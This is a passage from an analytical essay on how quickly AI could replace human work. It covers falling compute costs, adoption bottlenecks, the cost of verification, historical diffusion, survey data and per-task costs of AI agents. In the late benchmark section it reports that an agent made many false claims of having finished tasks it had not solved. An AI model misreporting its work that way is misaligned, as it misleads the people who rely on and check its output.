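If the yearly fall in cost went from threefold to tenfold, the pace of AI's spread would only about double, because each further factor of ten opens the same number of tasks to AI. This is probably the strongest point in favour of the gradual view. Even a tenfold fall every year would leave work for people until the sixth year.

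The pace of the spread depends heavily on how widely costs vary across tasks. If costs spanned three orders of magnitude, a tenfold yearly fall would open a third of all tasks to AI each year and all of them in three years, but if costs spanned twelve, it would take twelve years.

The gradual pace also depends on tasks being spread evenly. They might instead follow a bell curve centred on a thousandfold fall in cost, with a standard deviation of one factor of ten. The same tenfold yearly fall would then open about 2 per cent of tasks in the first year, 14 per cent in the second, 34 per cent in each of the next two, and then 14 and 2 per cent. A steady fall in cost can therefore produce a surge in adoption without any breakthrough. A sudden thousandfold gain would open half the tasks at once under either pattern.

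The example also assumes that the cost of compute is what keeps tasks from being automated, which isn't true of some work. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) studies computer vision, where a typical job is to classify images. Even when it assumes that the AI must match a worker who makes one decision every second, a high limit on the workload, running the model remains a small part of the total cost. Cheaper inference would therefore make few of these tasks worth automating, and it wouldn't help with tasks where checking the AI's work takes as long as doing the task.

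Buyers may also raise their standards as AI improves. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of running the best available model on three benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, even though the price per token generally fell, because the better results took much more computation. Firms that need only last year's quality pay less, but those that need the best system to match their competitors need more compute, which may cancel the saving.

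The table holds wages fixed and counts a task as open to AI when AI becomes cheaper than a worker. But wages would change as AI spread, as they do in Restrepo's model, and a firm may take years to switch to AI even when doing so would save money.

### What a steady fourfold fall adds up to

Genewein and colleagues calculate how far the cost of AI work could fall if efficiency gains continue steadily. They assume that hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5 each year and the efficiency of running models by a factor of about 3. Together these gains would make a fixed amount of AI work 4.5 times cheaper each year, which they round down to four. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten.

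Ten years at this rate would lower costs about a millionfold, the whole range in the example above. Small errors in the rate compound, however. At threefold a year, the $1 billion workload would still cost about $17,000 after ten years, and at twofold nearly $1 million. The hardware trend goes back six decades, but measurements of efficiency gains in running models cover less than one decade, so these gains are the less certain of the two factors as well as the larger.

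The projection covers only work that today's AI can do at some price. Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced systems may need much more compute and that a large share of useful work may require such systems. In contests such as cyber-defence, cheaper AI could lead both sides to use more of it. The researchers still think it highly plausible that at least today's abilities will become a commodity, even if their estimates are wrong by some orders of magnitude.

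### When gradual becomes hard to tell from fast

At these rates, a series of small improvements can transform an economy almost as abruptly as a breakthrough can. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could progress gradually for years while its share of the economy was too small to show up in total output, then overtake the rest.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* comments on the same essay and gives the arithmetic for AI whose output adds to that of people and triples every year. The following path holds human output constant at 100.

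| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Christiano's test counts growth as gradual if total output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. If AI output tripled every year while human output stayed constant, total output would almost double in the four years before its first one-year doubling. Slight growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this would barely pass as gradual. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, total output would grow by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the test would count this as fast even though AI would be improving just as smoothly. Genewein and colleagues assume that cost falls fourfold each year. With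 spending on compute held constant, that would quadruple the amount of AI work each year, which the test would count as fast if that work fully substitutes for human work.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls growth of this kind "continuous, but fast". Restrepo's smooth transition ends in similar growth, because output eventually grows at the same rate as compute, doubling every year if compute does.

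The distinction can disappear much earlier for people in a particular occupation. If the occupation's tasks need widely different amounts of compute, it would lose them over several years, and its workers could move to the tasks that remained. But if the cost of automation relative to the wage differed by at most a factor of four across its tasks, and fell steadily fourfold each year, then within a single year it could become cheaper to automate every task than to pay people to do it.

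## The case that price is not the main obstacle

Even if AI became cheaper than people for every task in an occupation within a year, employers might take decades to hand the work over. They would first have to reorganise their firms, satisfy regulators and find people to check the results. If those steps limit how fast employers adopt AI, they would put few general systems to work any sooner after a breakthrough that made AI ten times cheaper.

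### From capable models to useful products

The best-known case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and diffusion, which may require firms to change how they are organised. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they think their argument holds however fast research on AI methods becomes.

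Developers would still have to turn a cheaper architecture into products that people can rely on. That often takes real-world experience, which is slow to collect. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but their developers couldn't safely put them on every road at once, and the process took more than two decades. Office work is less dangerous, but much of what a firm knows is unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it inside each firm, and privacy rules can keep it from learning from other firms' data.

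Byrnes's general system would learn on the job, like a new employee. This would shorten the process but not eliminate it, since new employees often need months to learn how a firm works. The firm would only have to teach the system once, though, and could then run as many copies as it liked.

Narayanan and Kapoor find that some of the longest delays in adopting AI occur where mistakes do the most harm. They looked at about 50 ways organisations use predictions to make decisions about people, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Even random forests, a newer method that an ordinary laptop can run, were rare, so the price of computing can hardly explain the delay. They think a major reason is that complex models fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. The software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis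 that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly predicting a diagnosis that someone had already made.

These are narrow tools, and a general system might notice such a flaw by itself. But a hospital would still want proof before relying on the system, and collecting that proof requires patients and time.

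### Slow sectors and weak links

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) is optimistic about what AI will be able to do but expects it to add only about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, a figure he calls "very much a guess". If the economy would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI, the extra half point would make it about 16 per cent larger after 30 years than it would have been.

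One of Cowen's reasons is that inefficient sectors tend to take up a growing share of the economy. When factories become more productive, wages rise everywhere, so services that haven't become more productive, such as teaching, get more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this the Baumol-Bowen cost disease. Much of American output already comes from government or sectors it subsidises, and Cowen expects many of these to adopt AI slowly or use it badly.

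A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that people want the output of fast and slow sectors in fixed proportions, and that workers can move freely between them. If a share *s* of all work gains nothing from AI and the rest becomes *g* times as productive, total output is multiplied by

1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*g*)

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Output after a tenfold gain | Output after a hundredfold gain | Limit, however large the gain |
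|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |

When AI helps with only half of all work, raising the gain on that work from tenfold to a hundredfold increases total output by less than a tenth. When it helps with 95 per cent, the same improvement more than doubles output. Further efficiency gains therefore matter least while AI is kept out of a large part of the economy. The limit on output would also be weaker if people responded to high prices in the sectors AI helps least by buying something else.

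The same thing can happen within an industry, as in Yudkowsky's example of a vaccine that takes a day to design and far longer to approve. Cowen makes this point about new drugs and also mentions energy shortages and workers who hate AI.

He also draws on the O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this model, the worst performer can determine the productivity of a whole team. Suppose a job has five steps, people get each step right 90 per cent of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. The job then succeeds 59 per cent of the time. If AI takes over four of the steps and never makes a mistake, the success rate rises to 90 per cent, and a better AI model cannot raise it further unless the person doing the fifth step improves.

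These arguments imply a tighter limit on economic growth than on the spread of AI. Software companies could hand over most of their work to AI within a few years while universities changed little, and total output might grow barely faster than before. Cowen himself expects AI to spread faster than electricity, which he says arguably took up to forty years.

### Why checking may not get cheaper

Even a firm that wants to use AI needs some way to know whether the results are right. Catalini and colleagues model this with two cost curves. In words, they are:

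cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (compute × knowledge)

cost to verify = verifier's wage × feedback time ÷ verifier's experience

Knowledge includes both public science and a firm's private data. Feedback time is how long a mistake takes to come to light. It may be milliseconds for a program that won't compile and years for a bad investment in a start-up, though experienced people can often spot the mistake sooner.

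Doubling compute halves the cost to automate but leaves the cost to verify unchanged. As compute grows, AI can therefore cheaply do more tasks whose results nobody can afford to check. Hiring more experienced verifiers may not make checking cheaper. If feedback takes two hours and a verifier earns $60 an hour, checking costs $120. A verifier with twice the experience needs only one hour, but if she earns $180 an hour, checking costs $180.

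Verifiers may also become scarcer over time, because people learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it, and firms often give those tasks to AI first. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent in relative terms.

The theory fits the way AI first spread, through chat, images and short pieces of code that a user can check in seconds. But early models were also good at these things, so the pattern doesn't show that checking was the obstacle. The cost to verify is also less fixed than the formula suggests. When programmers write automatic tests, a computer does the checking, which gets cheaper as compute does. Experts who correct an AI system's mistakes also produce training data that can help automate their own judgement. Catalini and colleagues accept both points, but warn that an AI checking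 another AI may miss the same errors.

Firms may also decide not to check AI's work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to discourage this, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using. Catalini and colleagues expect market forces to encourage it in many cases, because a firm that skips the checks keeps the savings while others bear part of the risk. If so, a shortage of verifiers would make AI more dangerous without slowing its adoption much.

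Narayanan and Kapoor don't think people should review every result, since this would remove much of the benefit of automation. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems and specifying what they should do. If those methods work, review could take much less time per result, which would lower the minimum cost that review sets for AI work.

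People may also stay involved because near-perfect accuracy is expensive. According to *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy, so the cheapest arrangement is often for AI to do part of a task and people the rest. The paper estimates that, for a firm acting alone, automation is worthwhile for tasks that make up only about 11 per cent of the pay for work exposed to computer vision. The share rises sharply if one supplier serves the whole economy, because it can spread development costs over many customers. A general system that needed no further development for each task would avoid those costs.

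### Electric motors and computers

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share reached about half only around 1920. The economic historian Paul David gave these figures in a 1990 paper comparing the spread of electricity and the computer. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that electricity's effect on productivity took nearly 40 years to show.

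A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Owners had to place the machines along the shafts and keep the whole system turning even when they needed only a few of them. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor but kept the shafts, which saved little.

The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build factories around production lines. They also had to train and hire people differently, partly because workers in the new factories had more autonomy. No manual existed for any of this, so each industry had to experiment.

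Factory owners who had already bought electric motors gained little until they rebuilt their factories. This is better evidence that price was not the main obstacle than the slow spread of motors, because electricity was also becoming cheaper as motors spread. A firm that works mainly with documents and software has no factory to rebuild, so it could probably reorganise around AI faster.

Computers followed a similar path. The price of computing power fell for decades, yet American output per hour grew by only about 1.5 per cent a year between 1973 and 1995. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and economists call this the Solow paradox. From 1995, productivity grew at nearly twice the earlier rate for about a decade.

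The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues later offered another explanation, the "productivity J-curve", based on intangible investment. To benefit from computers, firms had to develop new procedures and retrain their staff. Official statistics include the cost of this work but mostly leave out the value of what it creates.

Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and their firm moves ten of them from production to designing new procedures. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity drops by a tenth even though the firm is building something valuable. When the ten return to production and the new procedures raise output to 120, measured productivity rises by a third. On a graph, the dip and later rise look like the letter J.

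Catalini and colleagues apply this explanation to AI. They cite an estimate that about 80 per cent of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to language models. Most of that exposure depends on additional software or on changes within the firm. If so, productivity could stay flat for years and then rise quickly. But a technology in the dip looks much like one that isn't very useful. Unlike electric motors, AI may shorten the dip by writing the additional software itself.

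### How far adoption has got

The US Census Bureau surveys American employers about AI every two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks in "producing goods or services", then broadened this to "any of its business functions" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Among businesses with at least 250 employees, about 12 per cent said yes to the narrower question in September 2025, and about 30 per cent said yes to the broader one by February 2026. Because the question changed, the jump should not be read as growth.

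The broader question gave the following results for all employers, which the consultancy Kent Applied collects in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

| Two weeks ending | Businesses that had used AI |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| 25 January 2026 | 18.9% |
| 3 May 2026 | 19.5% |
| 26 July 2026 | 21.8% |
| 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| 1 November 2026 (new wording) | 25.0% |

The bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, asking about "Super Intelligence" and noting that this was formerly called AI. In the first round with the new wording, "do not know" answers rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent, according to the International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Figures collected since then are therefore harder to compare with earlier ones.

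Before that change, the share of businesses using AI was rising by about 8 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would pass half near the end of 2029. The share of American workers using a computer at work rose by about 1.6 points a year between 1984 and 2003. AI seems to be spreading much faster, but the comparison is rough because one figure counts businesses and the other counts workers, and a business counts as a user even if it used AI only once in two weeks.

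Businesses have predicted their own adoption of AI fairly well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 per cent of businesses used AI and 22 per cent expected to within six months. In July, just under 22 per cent did. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that firms' plans at the start of 2025 had also been about right. Managers seem to plan adoption months ahead, with little sudden response to new models or lower prices.

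Other surveys give much higher figures because they cover different people and use different questions. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Census figure of about 18 per cent of firms at the end of 2025 with a survey of individuals, about 41 per cent of whom used generative AI for work. The Census figure also rises to 32 per cent when *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights firms by employment, because large firms use AI more than small ones.

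Firms that use AI often make only shallow use of it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) reports that 86 per cent of small-business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme used AI in August 2026, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations.

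Price can't explain why most American businesses report using no AI, since anyone can try a chatbot for free. It may explain why the businesses that do use AI don't give it more work, because an agent that works for hours can be expensive. Many firms may also have found that AI can't yet do what they need. The surveys don't separate these reasons, and the difference matters because a general system would by definition be able to do much more of the work.

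### Whether general AI would remove the bottlenecks

In the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham argues that bottlenecks of this kind exist only in a world that doesn't yet have AGI. He defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical work through a robot. By definition, then, it could replace any person who is a team's bottleneck.

Cunningham imagines 100 million AI workers, each equivalent to a person, whose number doubles every year. Eventually the total supply of labour would almost double each year too. In a standard growth model where labour receives two thirds of income, doubling the labour supply raises output by about 59% (a factor of 2^(2/3)), even if capital stays the same. Cunningham puts the rise at only a third, which seems to be a slip in his draft. As capital grew as well, output would come close to doubling every year.

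He has a separate answer to people who expect firms to adopt AI slowly. Suppose that potential output, meaning what the economy could produce by using AI fully, doubles every year, while firms close only 3.5 per cent of the gap between actual and potential output each year. At that rate, they would need 20 years to close half of a fixed gap.

| Year | Potential output | Actual output | Growth in actual output |
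|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.14 | 10% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.38 | 21% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.89 | 37% |
| 5 | 32 | 2.94 | 56% |

Slow adoption delays the boom by only a few years in this example, because closing even a small part of an enormous gap between actual and potential output adds a lot of output. This result depends on potential output doubling every year. If AI raised potential output by 10 per cent a year instead, actual output would be only about 6 per cent higher after five years, and slow adoption would be the main thing holding it back.

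The example also assumes that the parts of the economy that use AI can grow without the rest, which is impossible under the fixed proportions used earlier for slow sectors. Under those proportions, if firms handed 3.5 per cent of the remaining human work to AI each year, and that work then cost nothing, total output would grow by only about 3.6 per cent a year. After five years it would be about 20 per cent larger, whereas in Cunningham's example it almost triples. Much of the disagreement between Cunningham and Cowen is about whether the output of fast sectors can replace that of slow ones.

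Cunningham can reply that AGI could do the remaining human work too, so no work would have to stay slow. That reply is persuasive against the O-ring argument, at least for AI that meets his definition. But AI that is general in a weaker sense, able to do most cognitive work, could still leave tasks that only people can do. If those tasks made up a fifth of all work, and tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, output could rise at most fivefold, however little the AI cost.

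An AI that can do everything a person can do can also check results, so the shortage of skilled verifiers should disappear. But an employer would still need a reason to trust the AI that did the checking. A human expert who approves a design often takes legal responsibility for it, and being good at the work doesn't enable an AI system to do the same.

The law can also keep people in a job that AI does better. If only a licensed doctor may prescribe a drug, even a perfect AI doctor needs a human doctor to sign the prescription. Cunningham's argument about definitions doesn't apply here, because the AI can already do the job. He argues instead that the more AI could produce, the stronger the incentive to evade the rules or break away from the government that imposes them. That may be true, but we still don't know how long the rules would last. The people they protect would have more to lose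 as AI improved, and would presumably fight harder to keep the rules.

Physical limits, unlike laws, can't be repealed. Cunningham accepts that land, energy and minerals must eventually limit growth. Some processes also take time. Researchers testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks may have to follow patients for years to see who has one. AI might waste fewer trials by choosing better drugs to test, but cheaper AI wouldn't shorten the years of follow-up.

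## What the most capable systems cost when they first appear

The earlier figure of $187 an hour for a first general system was extrapolated from GPT-4's price, and measurements of working agents should be a better guide. People disagree on whether any model is general yet, so the closest thing to measure is the frontier cost, which is the cost of running the most capable model of the day. On the hardest tasks these models can do, the frontier cost has sometimes been higher than the cost of paying a person.

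### An hourly rate for AI agents

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, rates each model by the length of the tasks it can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people take. The 50 per cent time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the task length, in human time, at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people two hours, however long the model takes.

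In his December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord calculated an hourly cost for each model by dividing the cost of attempting a task at the model's horizon by the number of hours the task takes a human. If an attempt at a two-hour task costs $30, the hourly cost is $15.

Ord worked from a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows as spending on a task increases. He couldn't simply use METR's bills because METR keeps each agent running until its results stop improving, and sometimes much longer. The chart's line for people is nearly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The curves for AI models rise and then flatten.

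Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a line with a slope of one. Ord moved such a line until it just touched a model's curve. He calls the point of contact the sweet spot, where the model's hourly cost is lowest. Before that point, spending 10 per cent more increases the length of task the model can complete by more than 10 per cent, and after it by less. He also marked a saturation point, where spending 10 per cent more adds only 1 per cent to the task length, though he admits this cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

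All the models in his comparison were available by 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

| Who does the work | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 |
| Grok 4 at its sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 where its curve flattens | $13 |
| GPT-5 on 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 on two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 at its sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |

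All the models were much cheaper than the engineer at their sweet spots, but near the limit of their ability some were not. An attempt with GPT-5 cost about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, which is about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. Whether GPT-5 was cheaper than a person therefore depended on the length of the task. The first general systems may likewise be cheap for most of an occupation's tasks but more expensive than people for the longest ones.

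These rates cover one attempt, and at a 50 per cent horizon half the attempts fail. If the buyer can recognise a failure and each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, a completed task costs twice as much as a single attempt on average. An hour of successful work from o3 would then cost $700 at its full horizon and $80 at its sweet spot.

Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's models seemed so much more expensive than those of Anthropic and xAI. METR had apparently estimated the OpenAI models' prices from that of an older model, o1, and he thinks the true costs could be several times lower. If o3's true cost were a third of the estimate, it would be $117 rather than $350, slightly less than the engineer costs. Some curves also jump at the end because certain models submit their answer only at the last moment, which makes it harder to see where the curves flatten.

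He also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, and called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially. That trend is disputed, and his comparison is a weak basis for it because it includes only a handful of models and he did not plot their hourly costs against their release dates. His individual rates are more useful than the trend because, even if rough, they indicate how steeply cost can rise as a model nears the limit of what it can do.

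### How long a high launch price matters

The research organisation Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026 with *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* Its main objection is that he compared only models that were among the best when they came out. A buyer who waits can often get the same result from a newer, cheaper model.

Epoch AI's example is FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, a model called o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, roughly a ninth as many, for the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only to about a third. If o3's cost had fallen from $350 an hour at the same rate, it would have been slightly below the engineer's $120 after eight months.

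Ord had already written that buyers might have to wait for prices to fall. The two sides disagree more about how long the launch price will last than about the price itself. Epoch AI calculates that if the first AI able to reproduce a complex economic model's web interface costs $50,000 to run, the same job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years, provided prices keep falling at the fastest rate it has seen.

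It isn't certain that efficiency gains would make capable general agents cheap. Epoch AI suspects that a model below some minimum size cannot be a good general agent. Developers often make cheap models by training them to imitate expensive ones, but the copies tend to be more brittle and may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary work. A firm could then find that last year's level of ability had become cheap on FrontierMath but was still expensive for tasks such as its own accounting.

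All of this concerns LLMs. It cannot test Byrnes's forecast that general systems will use a different and much cheaper algorithm.

### What agents cost in late 2026

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 tasks. One task requires the agent to rewrite three software libraries. Another requires it to act as outside counsel in four legal matters, with about 600 documents to read. Here are four of the results.

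| Model | Cost per task attempted | Tasks solved | Cost per task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan hy4 | $3.71 | 15 | $19 |
| Kimi K3 | $32.09 | 17 | $145 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $67.60 | 32 | $163 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $397.16 | 37 | $838 |

The last column includes the cost of failed runs. Li and colleagues give the figures for hy4 and Astra, and the other two are the total bill divided by the number of solved tasks. Many of these researchers work at Tencent, which makes hy4.

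Astra solved five more of the 77 tasks than Sol did, but running it on all of them cost about $25,000 more, or roughly $5,000 for each additional solution. The last few tasks that the best model could solve were by far the most expensive.

Between 83 and 99 per cent of each model's spending went to tasks it never solved. Astra's attempts cost an average of $101 on tasks it solved and $664 on tasks it did not. Later hours also cost more because the model rereads a growing history. Across all models, the third hour accounted for 51 per cent of the spending and 21 per cent of the solutions. A solution in the third hour cost $708, compared with $90 in the first.

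A buyer could avoid much of this cost by stopping runs sooner. Astra found 34 of its 36 solutions within an hour (this count leaves out one task that the table includes). If its spending followed the average pattern, with 18 per cent in the first hour, stopping every run at that point would have cut the cost to about $160 per solved task.

The estimates also leave out the discount for repeated text. This matters a lot for Astra, which used 39.4 million tokens per task. At its list price of $10 per million input tokens, input accounts for nearly all of the estimated $397 per attempt. If all the input were billed at the discounted price of $1 per million, an attempt would cost about $43 and a solved task about $90. The real cost must be higher, since text isn't discounted the first time it is sent, but it could be far below the estimated $838 per solved task.

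Li and colleagues didn't time people on these tasks, so the results don't translate into an hourly rate. At $120 an hour, $838 pays for about seven hours of an engineer's work and $90 pays for 45 minutes. Some of the tasks would probably take a person days, and on those Astra could be much cheaper than an engineer even at $838. On a one-hour task, Astra could cost anywhere from slightly less than the engineer to about seven times as much.

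Automatic tests checked the work in this benchmark. In the runs it never solved, Astra made an average of 24 incorrect reports that it had finished. If a person paid $60 an hour did the checking instead and took ten minutes to reject each report, that would add an average of $240 to the cost of each failed run.

**Shorter tasks.** Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, tested seven models on 1,514 questions that required finding and combining data from files, databases and the web. They report the cost per question attempted, whether or not the answer was right. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their results. The final column also assumes that a person paid $60 an hour spends five minutes checking each answer.

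| Model | Cost per question | Accuracy | AI cost per correct answer | Cost with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $8.46 | 69.6% | $12.16 | $19.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.60 | 68.8% | $0.87 | $8.14 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | $0.055 | 14.9% | $0.37 | $33.93 |

Astra cost about 150 times as much per question as GLM, a small open model, but only 33 times as much per correct answer. If a person has to check the answers, GLM becomes the most expensive of the three systems, because that person must check nearly seven answers for every correct one. The calculation is rough, since the accuracy figure is an average over five benchmarks that differ in size and scoring method.

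Opus 5.5 came within a percentage point of Astra's accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost. Its actual cost may be lower, because the figure for Claude models includes no discount for repeated text. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in the same month that OpenAI released Astra, so buyers who wanted this level of accuracy didn't have to wait long for a lower price.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found a similar gap when it tested models on long AI research tasks in June and July 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with a score of 0.790 at $89.90 per attempt, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50. The scores count the best of three attempts at each task, so reaching them cost about $270 and $50 per task.

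Hourly figures can also mislead because they don't measure how much work an agent does in an hour. *AgentTime* (2026), which studied whether agents can control how long they work, used about $86,000 of model access at list prices in an experiment with some 1,700 hours of agent running time. That suggests a cost of at most about $50 an hour, but in an hour of running time an agent might do a day of human work or nothing useful.

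These figures all exclude the user's waiting time. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) estimates that a software task which cost $1.24 in model charges with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort cost $4.62 once that time was included. The higher figure assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting. Most of the extra cost disappears if the user starts an agent and turns to other work.

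### When the AI bill exceeds the payroll

Companies' accounts of their AI spending cover real work but rarely show what the money bought. Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, who said of his team in April 2026 that "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees".

His team is a poor example of ordinary office work because, as Tom's Hardware's *Talent over tokens* points out, it builds foundation models, the large models on which other AI products run. Training and testing such models takes a lot of compute, however few people do it. Catanzaro did not say how much of the compute did work that his employees would otherwise have done, so his remark does not give a cost per unit of labour.

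Ordinary bills are much smaller. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic expected developers to spend about $13 on each day they used its coding tool, which would pay for less than seven minutes of an engineer's time at $120 an hour. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months, and Fortune (2026) cites a report that it then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee, about 8 per cent of the cost of 160 hours of the same engineer's time. Uber told Axios that its total AI spending has been stable since April (*Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, 2026).

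At least one small company seems to spend more on AI than on people. The start-up Swan AI, with a team of four, spent over $113,000 on AI in a month, or about $28,000 per person. Its chief executive boasted about the bill because he wants to grow without hiring. The bill alone is not enough to tell whether the AI was cheaper than the employees he would otherwise have needed, or whether he was paying for work that no employee would have done.

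### The arithmetic of failure

The price per attempt is a poor guide to the cost of completing a long task if most attempts fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that an agent's results on METR's tasks roughly fitted a simple model in which each minute a person would need for the task carries the same chance of failure. This would happen if a task were a series of steps, each with the same small chance of ruining the attempt.

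Let *T* be the time a person needs for the task and *h* the agent's 50 per cent horizon, both in hours. The chance of success then halves with every *h* hours of task length:

*s* = 2^(−*T*/*h*)

If an attempt costs *a* dollars for each hour of human work, it costs *aT* in all. Dividing by the chance of success gives the cost per completed task:

*aT* · 2^(*T*/*h*)

A person costs *wT*, where *w* is the hourly wage. The agent is cheaper as long as 2^(*T*/*h*) is less than *w*/*a*, so the longest task for which it is worth using is

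*T*\* = *h* · log₂(*w*/*a*)

The longest task worth giving the agent grows in proportion to its horizon, but only logarithmically as its price falls. Suppose the engineer costs $120 an hour, the agent costs $15 for each hour of human work attempted, and the agent's horizon is two hours. The agent is then worth using for tasks of up to six hours. A tenfold price cut raises the limit to 12.6 hours, and another adds only 6.6 more. At the original price, doubling the horizon raises the limit to 12 hours, almost as much as the first price cut does, and a horizon ten times as long raises it to 60.

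Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, used this rule to argue that cheaper AI will not make long projects affordable. In her main example, an agent with a five-hour horizon needs an average of 256 attempts to complete one 40-hour task. The total cost is about $243,000, while a person would do the work for $6,000.

But in the February 2026 essay *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant failure rate and accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who found that agents become less likely to fail in each further minute once they are past the early part of a task. Hamilton's formula replaces *T*/*h* in the exponent with (*T*/*h*)^*b*. A *b* of one gives the constant failure rate, and Hamilton estimates that *b* is about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people.

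To make a 40-hour task affordable with the $15 agent with a two-hour horizon, the price would have to fall about 131,000-fold under the constant rate, but only about eightfold with *b* at 0.6.

Checking the agent's work changes the result again. The table shows the longest task for which the same agent is worth using. In the rows with checking, a person spends 12 minutes checking each attempt, successful or not, for every hour the task would take a human.

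| Assumptions | At $15 | After a tenfold price cut | With free compute | At $15 with twice the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate, no checking | 6 hours | 12.6 hours | no limit | 12 hours |
| Constant failure rate, with checking | 3.2 hours | 4.5 hours | 4.6 hours | 6.5 hours |
| Declining failure rate, no checking | 12.5 hours | 43 hours | no limit | 25 hours |
| Declining failure rate, with checking | 4.5 hours | 7.6 hours | 8.1 hours | 9 hours |

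Stakenborg's conclusion therefore holds mainly where people have to check the attempts. In those rows, doubling the horizon helps more than making compute free. Where a computer can check them, as with much software, and the failure rate declines, cutting the price tenfold helps far more than doubling the horizon.

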